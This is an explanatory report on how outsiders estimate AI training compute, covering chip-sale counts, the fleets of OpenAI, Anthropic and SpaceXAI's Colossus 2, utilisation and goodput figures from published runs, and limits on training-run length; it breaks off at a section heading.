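Chip sales provide the most complete count, because counting them doesn't require locating every data centre. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses these reports and analysts' estimates to estimate how many chips of each type the companies have sold. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of over 15 million. Epoch AI has since put the figure for the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents.

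A sale proves only that the supplier has delivered the chip. CoreWeave, a cloud company, once needed about three months to install its hardware, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200s for months after delivery. Epoch AI allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, which reduces Google's 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 3.42 million in operation. Sales figures also don't show how a company divides its chips between its own projects and its customers.

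Company statements vary widely in quality. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, described its chips in an S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Largely because of this filing, Epoch AI's 90% range for SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is narrow, at 587,000 to 787,000 H100-equivalents. Posts on X by Musk, who runs the company, are much less reliable, as the record of Colossus 2 below shows.

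The S-1 lists a first group of about 110,000 "GB200 processors" at Colossus 2, with about 210 megawatts of "compute power". The count is ambiguous because "GB200" can refer to one processor or to a module that contains two. Dividing the power by the count gives about 1,900 watts per GB200, close to the 1,833 watts that Epoch AI calculates for a single processor and its share of the server. The 110,000 must therefore be single processors, and the 210 megawatts must exclude the rest of the building's equipment.

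If a developer rents its chips, its cloud spending can be used to estimate how many it has. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI fits a growth curve to these totals and estimates that Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of $3.58 billion at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per hour for each H100-equivalent, that would pay for 209,000 H100-equivalents year-round.

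The price is an assumption, though, and bills may include things other than chips. An annual total doesn't show how fast spending was growing in December. A lab whose parent company owns its chips, such as Google DeepMind, may have no cloud bill to work from.

### OpenAI's fleet

OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, and it estimated 1.9 for the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from the last figure, Epoch AI gives each uncertain quantity a range and repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges.

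| Step | Middle value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power disclosed by OpenAI | 1,900 MW | – |
| Correction for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Correction in case the figure includes cooling | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Correction for the accuracy of OpenAI's figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Delay between sale and use of the chips | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
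| Overhead for equipment outside the servers | × 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| Fleet in H100-equivalents | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

The power figure needs correction because OpenAI didn't specify what it covers. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because the alternative would imply a surprisingly small fleet of just over 1 million H100-equivalents. The 10% chance that OpenAI meant something else accounts for much of the lower end of the range.

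The next step is to decide which chips used this power. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. More than two-thirds of the 1.9 gigawatts arrived in 2025, when Nvidia's customers were switching from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to Blackwell. A megawatt can power Hopper chips equivalent to about 690 H100s, or Blackwell chips equivalent to about 1,210. If OpenAI's chips took longer to come into use, more of those that arrived in 2025 were Hoppers, and the fleet was smaller in H100-equivalents. Varying this delay alone can lower the result by 17% or raise it by 16%.

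The main calculation can be approximated by hand. If half the power goes to each generation, a megawatt supplies about 945 H100-equivalents, so 1,950 megawatts supply about 1.84 million. Epoch AI's figure is 6% lower, at least partly because the fleet also contains some older and less efficient A100s. The assumed mix of chips is harder to check. If OpenAI's suppliers gave it more than its share of the newest chips, the fleet was larger than this method estimates.

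Cloud spending provides a second estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, from which Epoch AI calculates 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The agreement with the power estimate is encouraging because the two methods rely on different assumptions, one about rental prices and the other about watts per chip. But for the end of 2024 the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000, a difference of about a third, so the close match a year later may be partly luck. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because it requires fewer assumptions about how spending changed within the year.

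Both figures probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise each figure by up to about 25%. Leaving those chips out makes sense when calculating a ceiling for training, since OpenAI may not be able to move them to other work.

### Anthropic's fleet

Anthropic hasn't published a comparable power figure. The best available estimate, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. As a competitor, OpenAI may have had an interest in making Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

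Anthropic's chips are also more varied. It uses Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, so Nvidia's sales mix doesn't represent the whole fleet. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 accounts for 52% of the power, at 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and that the other chips average 977. The combined average is about 865 per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The top of the range is about twice the bottom, compared with 1.75 times for OpenAI.

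Most of this uncertainty comes from the power figure. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% would reduce the total by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million. But Trainium2's efficiency is an estimate, because Amazon hasn't published how much power its servers use.

Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but according to OpenAI's memo, Anthropic had about 75% as much power. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or the two figures may cover different things. Evidence from individual data centres supports the larger fleet implied by the power figure. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, providing 470,000 H100-equivalents. A site in Mississippi probably added about 200,000 more H100-equivalents. With the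 Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rents, a total above 1 million is plausible.

### Announced, installed and powered chips at Colossus 2

A company may announce chips long before it has them and install them before it has the electricity and cooling to run them. Only powered chips can train a model. At Colossus 2, the number of powered chips has often been far below the number announced.

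In January 2026, Musk said that the site had begun operating. The German technology site Hardwareluxx reported a power draw of 1 gigawatt and about 550,000 chips already in use, with 1.5 gigawatts to follow by April. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images and the S-1 that the site had 239 megawatts of IT power on 13 January, enough for 110,000 chips. Running 550,000 would have taken about 1,150 megawatts. *Spam и Gun Range*, from the Russian technology site ServerNews, cites an analysis of satellite images that found cooling for only 350 megawatts. ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* puts the power supply that month at 0.4 gigawatts. SpaceXAI may have had more chips in storage, but it can't have been running close to 550,000. A ceiling based on 550,000 chips would have been five times too high.

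| Date | Announced by Musk or reported in the press | Epoch AI's estimate of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1 GW and about 550,000 chips in use | 239 MW, 110,000 chips (278,000 H100-equivalents) |
| April 2026 | 1.5 GW, as announced in January | 490 MW, 220,000 chips (556,000) |
| June 2026 | – | 946 MW, 440,000 chips (1.11 million) |
| September 2026 | 550,000 chips in use, 220,000 more within about a week | – |
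| November 2026 | A further 220,000 chips, as announced in September | 946 to 1,246 MW (1.1 to 1.5 million) |
| End of 2026 | About 1.2 million chips | – |
| February 2027 | – | 1,531 MW (1.82 million), projected |

Musk put the number of chips in use on 25 September at 550,000, the same number that Hardwareluxx had reported eight months earlier, but this time it was believable. It was 110,000 more than Epoch AI's figure for June, and the extra 110,000 chips would need roughly 240 megawatts. Epoch AI's survey still gave 946 megawatts on 27 November, but Epoch AI has also listed the site at 1,246 megawatts. The higher figure fits both Musk's count and the 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI gave on 5 November, so SpaceXAI probably added chips after June. However, Epoch AI also draws on Musk's posts, so the two sources are not fully independent. The safest estimate for November is between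 440,000 and 590,000 powered chips.

The later announcements are more doubtful. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk expected 220,000 more chips to be operational within about a week, another 220,000 in November and a third batch by late December "if we get lucky". The first batch alone would have brought the site to 770,000 chips, or 1.95 million H100-equivalents, well above even Epoch AI's higher figure for November.

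On 31 October, Musk announced two more buildings, Gun Range and Spam, which would together hold 420,000 chips. Tesla Mag's *Un stand de tir et un entrepôt de Spam* points out that all the details came from Musk's posts and that the opening dates were targets. A few days later, ServerNews noted that buildings were going up quickly but might not contain any racks yet.

A site can also have electricity before it has the chips to use it. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1.3 gigawatts of generating capacity at Colossus 2, next to a satellite image from May 2026. Epoch AI's estimates of the site's IT power were rising from 490 to 946 megawatts at that time. Environmental rules may also prevent the owner from using all the generating capacity it has installed. According to ServerNews, the site's 89 gas turbines could generate about 2.5 gigawatts, but regulators will allow only 1.24.

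In December, Skidmore (2026) reported in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that the regional electricity utility had connected the site to its grid. Musk said this would add "almost a gigawatt", but the utility did not confirm that figure or how much power was available immediately. Musk also claims more than 1 gigawatt of IT capacity across SpaceX's Memphis sites. Skidmore notes that it is unclear how much of this is running and how much is installed but without power.

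### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, which is easy to misread from a data sheet. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3.958e15 FLOP/s, but that is its speed with sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI uses half that number because, to the best of its knowledge, frontier training runs don't use sparsity. Someone who forgets to halve the listed speed of a new chip will count twice as many H100-equivalents as there are.

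Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed because it believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic. For runs that still use 16-bit arithmetic, the measure works only if a chip's 16-bit speed is about half its 8-bit speed, as on the H100. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but runs no faster at 8 bits counts as half an H100-equivalent, although it would do as much work in a 16-bit run as an H100. The measure would overstate a chip designed to be especially fast at 8 bits for those runs. Epoch AI also accepts 8-bit speeds for whole numbers, although training normally needs fractions. If developers move to 4-bit training, the measure will understate chips that gain speed from it.

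The measure also leaves out the connections between chips. Musk said that Spam would run finished models for users, with a "much simpler" network and half as much optical fibre as the training buildings. Its roughly 200,000 chips would still count as 500,000 H100-equivalents, the same as in a training building. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic because its mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips is inefficient for training SpaceXAI's Grok models. Adding its 276,000 H100-equivalents to those of Colossus 2 would therefore overstate how large a training run across both sites could be.

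### How much of the world the survey covers

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. In September, when the survey included 86 sites, the estimate was 44%. The world total comes from chip sales, so errors in the sales data also affect the estimated share.

The survey leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, with a few exceptions. It also misses many sites below 100 megawatts and covers the United States better than other countries. These gaps matter little in the search for the largest single site, because a data centre the size of Colossus 2 is hard to hide from satellites and local newspapers. They matter much more for a developer's fleet, which may include dozens of smaller sites. Even at known sites, contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret.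 Adding up known buildings would therefore give too low a figure for OpenAI or Anthropic, so Epoch AI starts from power figures for the whole company.

Analysts also disagree about sites that everyone can see. *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter datacenterrichness, notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders can't easily find out why because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies and doesn't publish it. Epoch AI publishes its methods, but the Federation points out that they don't explain in detail how to interpret satellite images.

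## Utilisation and run duration

Two runs on the same chips can differ severalfold in FLOP, because the total also depends on how fast the chips actually worked and for how long. Satellite images show neither, and developers of the largest models rarely publish either. The best evidence comes from technical reports by smaller developers and from Meta's account of a model it released in 2024.

### What utilisation measures

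Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, compares the operations that training mathematically requires with the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{required FLOP per token}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip}}$$

Each token requires about six operations per active parameter. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the forward calculation takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward calculation, which determines how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. The developer can measure the tokens per second directly. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the 16,384 H100s training its largest model each performed about 400 trillion useful operations per second. Their 16-bit peak is 989 trillion, which gives an MFU of about 41%.

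Some developers report hardware FLOP utilisation instead, which is higher. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines model FLOPs as the operations required for one forward and one backward pass, however the software carries them out. Hardware FLOPs also include the repeated operations. Recalculating everything adds a second forward pass, so the chips do four units of work where training requires three. In one case in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), counting the repeats raised the reported utilisation from 26% to 33%, although the model learned no faster. Training compute normally excludes these repeats, so using the hardware figure in the equation overstates the total by up to a third.

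Monitoring software also shows a "GPU utilization" percentage, which is a different measure from MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that this percentage can stay high while MFU drops, because the chip is busy moving data instead of calculating.

None of these percentages covers the time when a cluster makes no progress at all. The AI company Reflection tracks that separately in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), under the name goodput. Goodput is the share of elapsed time that went into training steps the final model retains. It excludes restarts, and also any steps that the developer loses by going back to an earlier saved copy. If the time in the equation is calendar time, the equation needs both factors:

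$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{MFU} \times \text{goodput} \times \text{elapsed seconds}$$

Beam is a good test because Reflection published every input. It pre-trained the model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips in 21.9 days, with an average MFU of 18% and a goodput of 77%. Reflection puts the chip's 16-bit peak at 2.25e15 FLOP/s, so the equation gives 3.6e24 FLOP. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3e24 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. The two results differ by less than 10%.

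The chips therefore did useful work at an average of only 13–14% of their peak speed over the whole 21.9 days. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates, and assumed 40% utilisation throughout, would have estimated 1.0e25 FLOP, about three times the actual figure.

Even MFU depends on which operations developers count and which peak speed they use. A language model relates each token only to earlier ones, so nearly half of the full table of token pairs is unnecessary. Some developers count the whole table anyway, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports MFU both ways. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safer training data, reports a measured speed of 558 trillion operations per second on each H100. That is 56% of Nvidia's stated peak, but 70% of the highest speed that other engineers think the chip can reach in practice.

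### Why chips run below their peak

Communication is the main reason utilisation falls as runs grow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that exchanging parameters and gradients lowers utilisation by 10–15% on 64 chips. Dividing the layers among four groups of chips lowers it by another 15–25%, because the later groups are idle until the first results reach them.

Meta's figures show the effect at a larger scale. Llama 3's training reached 43% utilisation on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. Meta kept the batch size the same when it doubled the number of chips, so each chip had less work between data exchanges. Far larger runs would eventually reach the data-movement limit described earlier.

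Training on longer sequences lowers utilisation further. Llama 3's utilisation fell to 38% when Meta switched from sequences of about 8,000 tokens to about 131,000. Beam's MFU fell much more steeply, from 21% in normal pre-training to 13.7% in a later stage with 32,000-token sequences and 7.7% with 512,000. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a similar pattern on older A100 chips, with 21% in pre-training and 8–14% in later stages. A single figure for a whole run can therefore hide large differences between its stages, though the slow stages are usually short.

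Software can greatly affect training speed. Reflection's engineers found that one routine in Beam occupied so much of each chip that communication had to wait, and replacing it shortened every training step by 10%. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning machines to a job at random instead of choosing neighbours can make training two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Some developers give up speed deliberately. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run designed so that outsiders could reproduce it bit for bit. The software for this held MFU at around 5%, about a tenth of what ordinary optimised software would have achieved.

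### Failures and restarts

The chips in a pre-training run work in step, so one broken chip can stop all the others. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, of which it had planned 47, mostly for maintenance. About 78% of the remaining 419 came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because its software handled nearly every interruption and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

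Two years earlier, Meta had done much worse with OPT-175B. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that the run, on 992 A100s, was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks, and that failures took up 56% of the total time.

Reflection had to restart the Beam run 103 times in about 20 days, or once every 4.7 hours. The median restart took 9.7 minutes. The chips then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed, and 50 minutes to reach 95%, so a typical failure disrupted training for about an hour. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had recovered. Reflection counts the slow recovery against MFU and only the standstill against goodput, so the two figures have to come from the same source. It also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the run's 21.9 days. After a planned relaunch with several fixes,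 goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3% for the last fifth of the training steps.

Larger companies have reported better results. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a three-month run by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that used 9,600 chips and spent 97% of its time on effective training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that recovering from a failure often takes more than 10 minutes on 10,000 chips. If a run hangs without crashing, the problem may go unnoticed for 30 or 60 minutes, until a timer expires.

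Small teams lose more time because someone has to notice the failure. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a run on 504 chips in which manual recovery took a median of 3.3 hours, and up to 53 hours when a failure happened at night or at a weekend. Automatic restarts took a median of 1.9 hours, but that figure is based on only four cases.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. At Llama 3's rate of unexpected interruptions per chip, a run on 200,000 chips would stop about every 15 minutes. With recoveries as slow as Beam's, it would hardly make progress. A developer training at this scale must have more reliable machines or a way to replace a failed one while the others keep working. The goodput figures above come from runs on at most 16,384 chips, so they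 are weak evidence for clusters ten times that size.

### Measured values

Most of the recent figures are below Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50%. The table also includes *Mecellem Models* (2026), a project that further trained small existing models on Turkish legal text.

| Run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| Deep Ignorance (2025) | 128 H100s | 56% |
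| Mecellem, two models (2026) | Up to 400 H100s | 19–21% (medians) |
| EngGPT2, pre-training (2026) | A100s | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| Open-1B (2026) | 48 GPUs | About 5% |
| Beam, pre-training (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 21% when steady, 18% on average |
| Beam, longer sequences (2026) | GB300s | 7.7–13.7% |

The 2026 averages are all below 30%. Most of these runs are small, though, and their developers had less reason to optimise than a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. Beam, the most relevant of them, used GB300s, which have 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100. At their best sustained rate, its chips each performed about 470 trillion useful operations per second, only 18% more than Llama 3's H100s. This is probably partly because Beam, like many recent models, is sparse. Only 8 of its 256 experts per layer process each token, so its chips do less arithmetic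 for the data they move.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for pre-training by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The range is lower than Epoch AI's usual one because the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has slower memory and connections.

For the leading American developers, 30–50% utilisation is still a reasonable assumption, but the lower half of the range looks more likely for sparse models on new chips. An estimate of the largest possible run should assume the utilisation a skilled developer could achieve, so the 35% in the earlier calculations is defensible. For estimating a run that has already taken place, typical utilisation matters more. At Beam's overall 13%, a 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would produce 1.7e27 FLOP, compared with 4.5e27 at 35%.

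Spare chips reduce the total a little more. Reflection used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the run and kept the rest as replacements or for less important work. The run's 6,144 chips therefore occupied racks that held 6,912, so counting every installed chip would overestimate the run by another 12.5%.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pre-training because much of the time goes into generating attempts. In pre-training, a chip reads a parameter from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens of existing text. When the model generates text, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the parameters again for every token. Each read serves only the responses the chip is generating at that moment. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the chip can generate text, and most of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

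Responses also vary in length. In the simplest arrangement, all chips wait for the longest response to finish before the model learns from any response. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that generation took about 70% of each training step in experiments on 32 H800s, and that chips sat idle after finishing their short responses. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a more extreme case, with 256 responses on 16 chips. For between 30% and 80% of the generation time, eight or fewer responses were still unfinished, which is at most one for every two chips.

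A developer can avoid much of this waiting by letting some chips generate while others train. Reflection did so for Beam, with 3.9 to 5.4 generating chips for each training chip. But this means that around four-fifths of the chips were generating, which uses less of their arithmetic capacity than training does.

Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the text of their article, but 1–10% in its appendix. They don't reconcile the two ranges, and the choice between them affects estimates of how much compute a run used. Beam's main reinforcement learning campaign used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, 2.2 times the chip time of its pre-training. At peak speed, those chips could have performed 5.7e25 FLOP in that time.

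| Assumed utilisation | FLOP in the campaign | Compared with Beam's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7e23 | One-sixth |
| 5% | 2.9e24 | Slightly less |
| 10% | 5.7e24 | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 1.1e25 | 3.4 times |

So even with the chips and the duration known, reinforcement learning could have been a minor addition to Beam's training compute or most of it. Outsiders face the same problem with any developer that uses a lot of chip time for reinforcement learning, and applying a pre-training utilisation to all of that developer's chip time would overestimate its training compute.

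### Errors from numerical precision

Suppose an outsider knows that a developer used 100,000 H100s for 100 days and assumes 40% utilisation, but doesn't know the precision. The run comes to 3.4e26 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic and 6.8e26 with 8-bit, so assuming the wrong one makes the estimate half or double the true figure. The error can be larger with older chips. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single V100 for a week. Its developers didn't report the precision or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, and these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

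Even with the right precision, an outsider can miscalculate a run's speed by taking the utilisation from a source that used a different peak. Llama 3's 41% utilisation is relative to the H100's 16-bit peak. Multiplying it by the 8-bit peak gives 811 trillion operations per second, twice what Meta measured. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses 4-bit arithmetic in its experiments but measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak, so its utilisation figures can exceed 100%.

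Real runs seldom get the full benefit of lower precision because developers keep sensitive steps in more precise formats, as Reflection did even in a run that mostly used 16-bit numbers. A developer's utilisation is therefore likely to be lower when measured against the 8-bit peak than against the 16-bit peak. Anyone who switches to the 8-bit peak without lowering the utilisation will overestimate the compute.

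Sources sometimes give different peak speeds for the same chip. Denain and Wu use 1.513e15 FLOP/s for the H800 at 8 bits, about 1.5 times its 16-bit speed, but they also note that the H800 has the same peak speeds as the H100, whose 8-bit figure is 1.979e15. The discrepancy affects only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, but raises its estimated training cost by about 30%.

Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, the record holder, are 5e26 FLOP and 246 million H100-hours. By a similar calculation, these imply a utilisation of 57% against the 16-bit peak or 29% against the 8-bit peak. A rate of 57% would be higher than any in the table above, even though the run also included a great deal of reinforcement learning. Either xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the training, or one of the two figures is inaccurate.

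### Inferring how long a run took

If a developer doesn't publish the duration, outsiders have to work it out from dates. A run normally starts after its cluster opens and ends before the developer releases the model. Staff remarks can narrow the interval, for instance if an executive mentions in an interview that training has begun or that a model has just finished pre-training. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports for both the duration and the hardware, so Epoch AI gives the estimate its lowest confidence grade.

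The interval between two public dates, such as a cluster's opening and a model's release, is nearly always longer than the training run. For example, a cluster might open on 1 January and its developer might release a model trained on it on 30 June, 180 days later. The engineers might spend January replacing faulty parts and February on experiments, pre-train from March to May, and use June for reinforcement learning and safety tests. With a goodput of 90%, the 92 days of pre-training amount to about 83 days of progress. An estimate based on all 180 days would be more than twice the actual pre-training compute.

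Each of these delays has occurred in real runs. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that the new Spanish supercomputer used to train Salamandra, a family of European language models, had more faulty chips than usual and needed extra maintenance and tests. Once other users had access, Salamandra's jobs also had to wait in a queue. Open-1B took 29.5 days from start to finish, of which 27.8 were training. These losses are small compared with the months that can pass between the end of training and a release.

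Opening dates aren't a perfect limit on when training could have started, either. Salamandra's developers began training before the supercomputer had officially entered service, and a company can start training in the first finished hall of a larger site before the rest is complete.

Secondary sources can misstate published durations. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* describes Llama 3 as a training run on 16,384 H100s "over 54 days", but in Meta's paper, 54 days is only the part of pre-training for which Meta counted interruptions.

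### The longest useful run

A developer could in principle make up for a shortage of chips by training for years. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argue in *The longest training run* that this would be a mistake, because a run that starts later can use better chips and outperform a very long one.

In the simplest version, a developer with a fixed budget wants as much compute as possible by a deadline *T*. It buys all its chips at the start of the run, at time *S*, and uses them until the deadline. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g*, from *H*₀ at time zero. Each dollar then yields

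$$F(S) = H_0 e^{gS} (T - S)$$

Starting later increases the first factor and reduces the second. To find the best starting time, set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{dF}{dS} = H_0 e^{gS}\left[g(T - S) - 1\right] = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T - S = \frac{1}{g}$$

Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles every 2.46 years, which makes *g* equal to 0.281 per year and the best run length 3.55 years. Chips bought a year later then give 32% more performance for the same money. A developer with five years left should wait, because four years on the better chips provide as much computation as 5.3 years on the old ones. A developer with two years left should start at once, because one year on the better chips provides only as much as 1.3 years on the old ones.

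While a developer waits, budgets also grow and researchers find algorithms that need less compute for the same result. In the simple model, the growth rates add up, so the best run is shorter.

| What improves with waiting | Combined rate per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.281 | 3.55 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.22 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

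The rows with budgets assume that the developer can't add chips during the run. If it can, it has no reason to wait for more money, because it can start now and spend new funds as they arrive. The best length then returns to 3.55 years if only chips and budgets improve. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer can add new chips during the run but the algorithm stays fixed from the start, and found a best length of 10.2 months.

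Epoch AI now considers it feasible to add chips during a run and leaves budgets out of its main calculation. It uses newer estimates, in which algorithms improve threefold a year and chips by a factor of 1.35. The combined rate of 1.40 gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2. The familiar figure of about nine months therefore has two separate derivations, one based on rising budgets and the other on fast algorithmic progress, and their agreement is mostly a coincidence.

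Epoch AI finds that training time for 38 leading language models released since 2020 grew 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 1.5. On this trend, runs would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, though it could happen anytime from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers could no longer increase compute by training for longer, and would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

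The trend implies that a leading run in late 2026 would last about seven months, twice the 100 days assumed for the ceilings earlier. Doubling the length of a run on a growing site less than doubles the ceiling, because the run has to start when the site has fewer chips. A 220-day run on Colossus 2 that ended on 5 November would have had to start on 30 March, when the site had only a quarter of its June capacity. If SpaceXAI added each batch of chips to the run as it came online, and the site then stayed at its June capacity of 1.1 million H100-equivalents until the end, the total would be about 6.0e27 FLOP. That is 1.8 times the 3.3e27 FLOP that the same 1.1 million would produce in 100 days.

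### Evidence against the model

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, the result of a 2023 research programme with students at Harvard, tested the theory on 95 past runs with known durations. If developers weighed better chips against a longer run, they would buy up-to-date hardware, and runs that started earlier and lasted longer would use worse chips. The study found neither pattern. The average run used a chip that was 2.54 years out of date and cost roughly twice as much as the best available for the same computing speed. In almost every year, the length of a run was unrelated to its chips' speed per dollar.

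The study also identifies two weak assumptions in the model. The model assumes that chips improve smoothly, but new ones arrive every year or two, so postponing a run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. It also treats chips as worthless after the deadline, although a developer keeps them and can use them for something else. The second assumption is especially damaging because it让 a 100-day run appear to get only about a fifth as much compute per dollar as a run of 3.55 years. No company with other uses for its chips would compare the two runs that way. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who rents chips should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a great many.

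Researchers from the open-source group EleutherAI, consulted for the study, said they don't plan around future hardware because they can't predict it. They also claimed that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through. If so, even OpenAI would have misjudged the run's duration at the start.

The limits held up better than the reasoning behind them. The longest run in the data lasted six months, longer than only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months at the time. The study gives its own rough limit of about six months for runs before 2030. However, its separate test of large runs included anything above 1e20 FLOP, one five-millionth of Grok 4's training compute, so the results may not apply to today's leading developers, who buy new chips as fast as Nvidia can deliver them. Nine months is best treated as a plausible guess about how long developers will choose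 to train, and a strict ceiling can't rely on it because nothing technical prevents a longer run.

### One cluster, many possible totals

Suppose outsiders have established that a developer trained a model on 200,000 H100-equivalents with 16-bit arithmetic. They know nothing else about the run. At 30% utilisation for 60 days, it would come to

$$200{,}000 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.30 \times 60 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.1\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

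At 50% utilisation for 150 days, the total is 1.3e27 FLOP, more than four times as much. The table gives the totals in between and has a row for Beam's overall rate of about 13%, which includes time lost to failures.

| Utilisation | 60 days | 100 days | 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.3e26 | 2.2e26 | 3.3e26 |
| 30% | 3.1e26 | 5.1e26 | 7.7e26 |
| 40% | 4.1e26 | 6.8e26 | 1.0e27 |
| 50% | 5.1e26 | 8.5e26 | 1.3e27 |

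If the run might have used 8-bit arithmetic, every figure could be up to twice as high, and the possible totals would range from 1.3e26 to 2.6e27 FLOP, a factor of 20. The record, Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP, is near the middle of that range. Even with a perfect count of the chips, we therefore couldn't tell whether this developer had broken the record or fallen well short of it.

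## Estimating training compute from the model itself

Outsiders can also estimate the size of a run without knowing anything about the data centre. The number of operations depends almost entirely on the model's size and the amount of text it trained on. Epoch AI prefers this method whenever a developer publishes both figures, because it avoids having to guess the utilisation. The developers of the leading closed models publish neither, so outsiders have to infer them from prices, speeds and test scores.

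### Six operations per parameter per token

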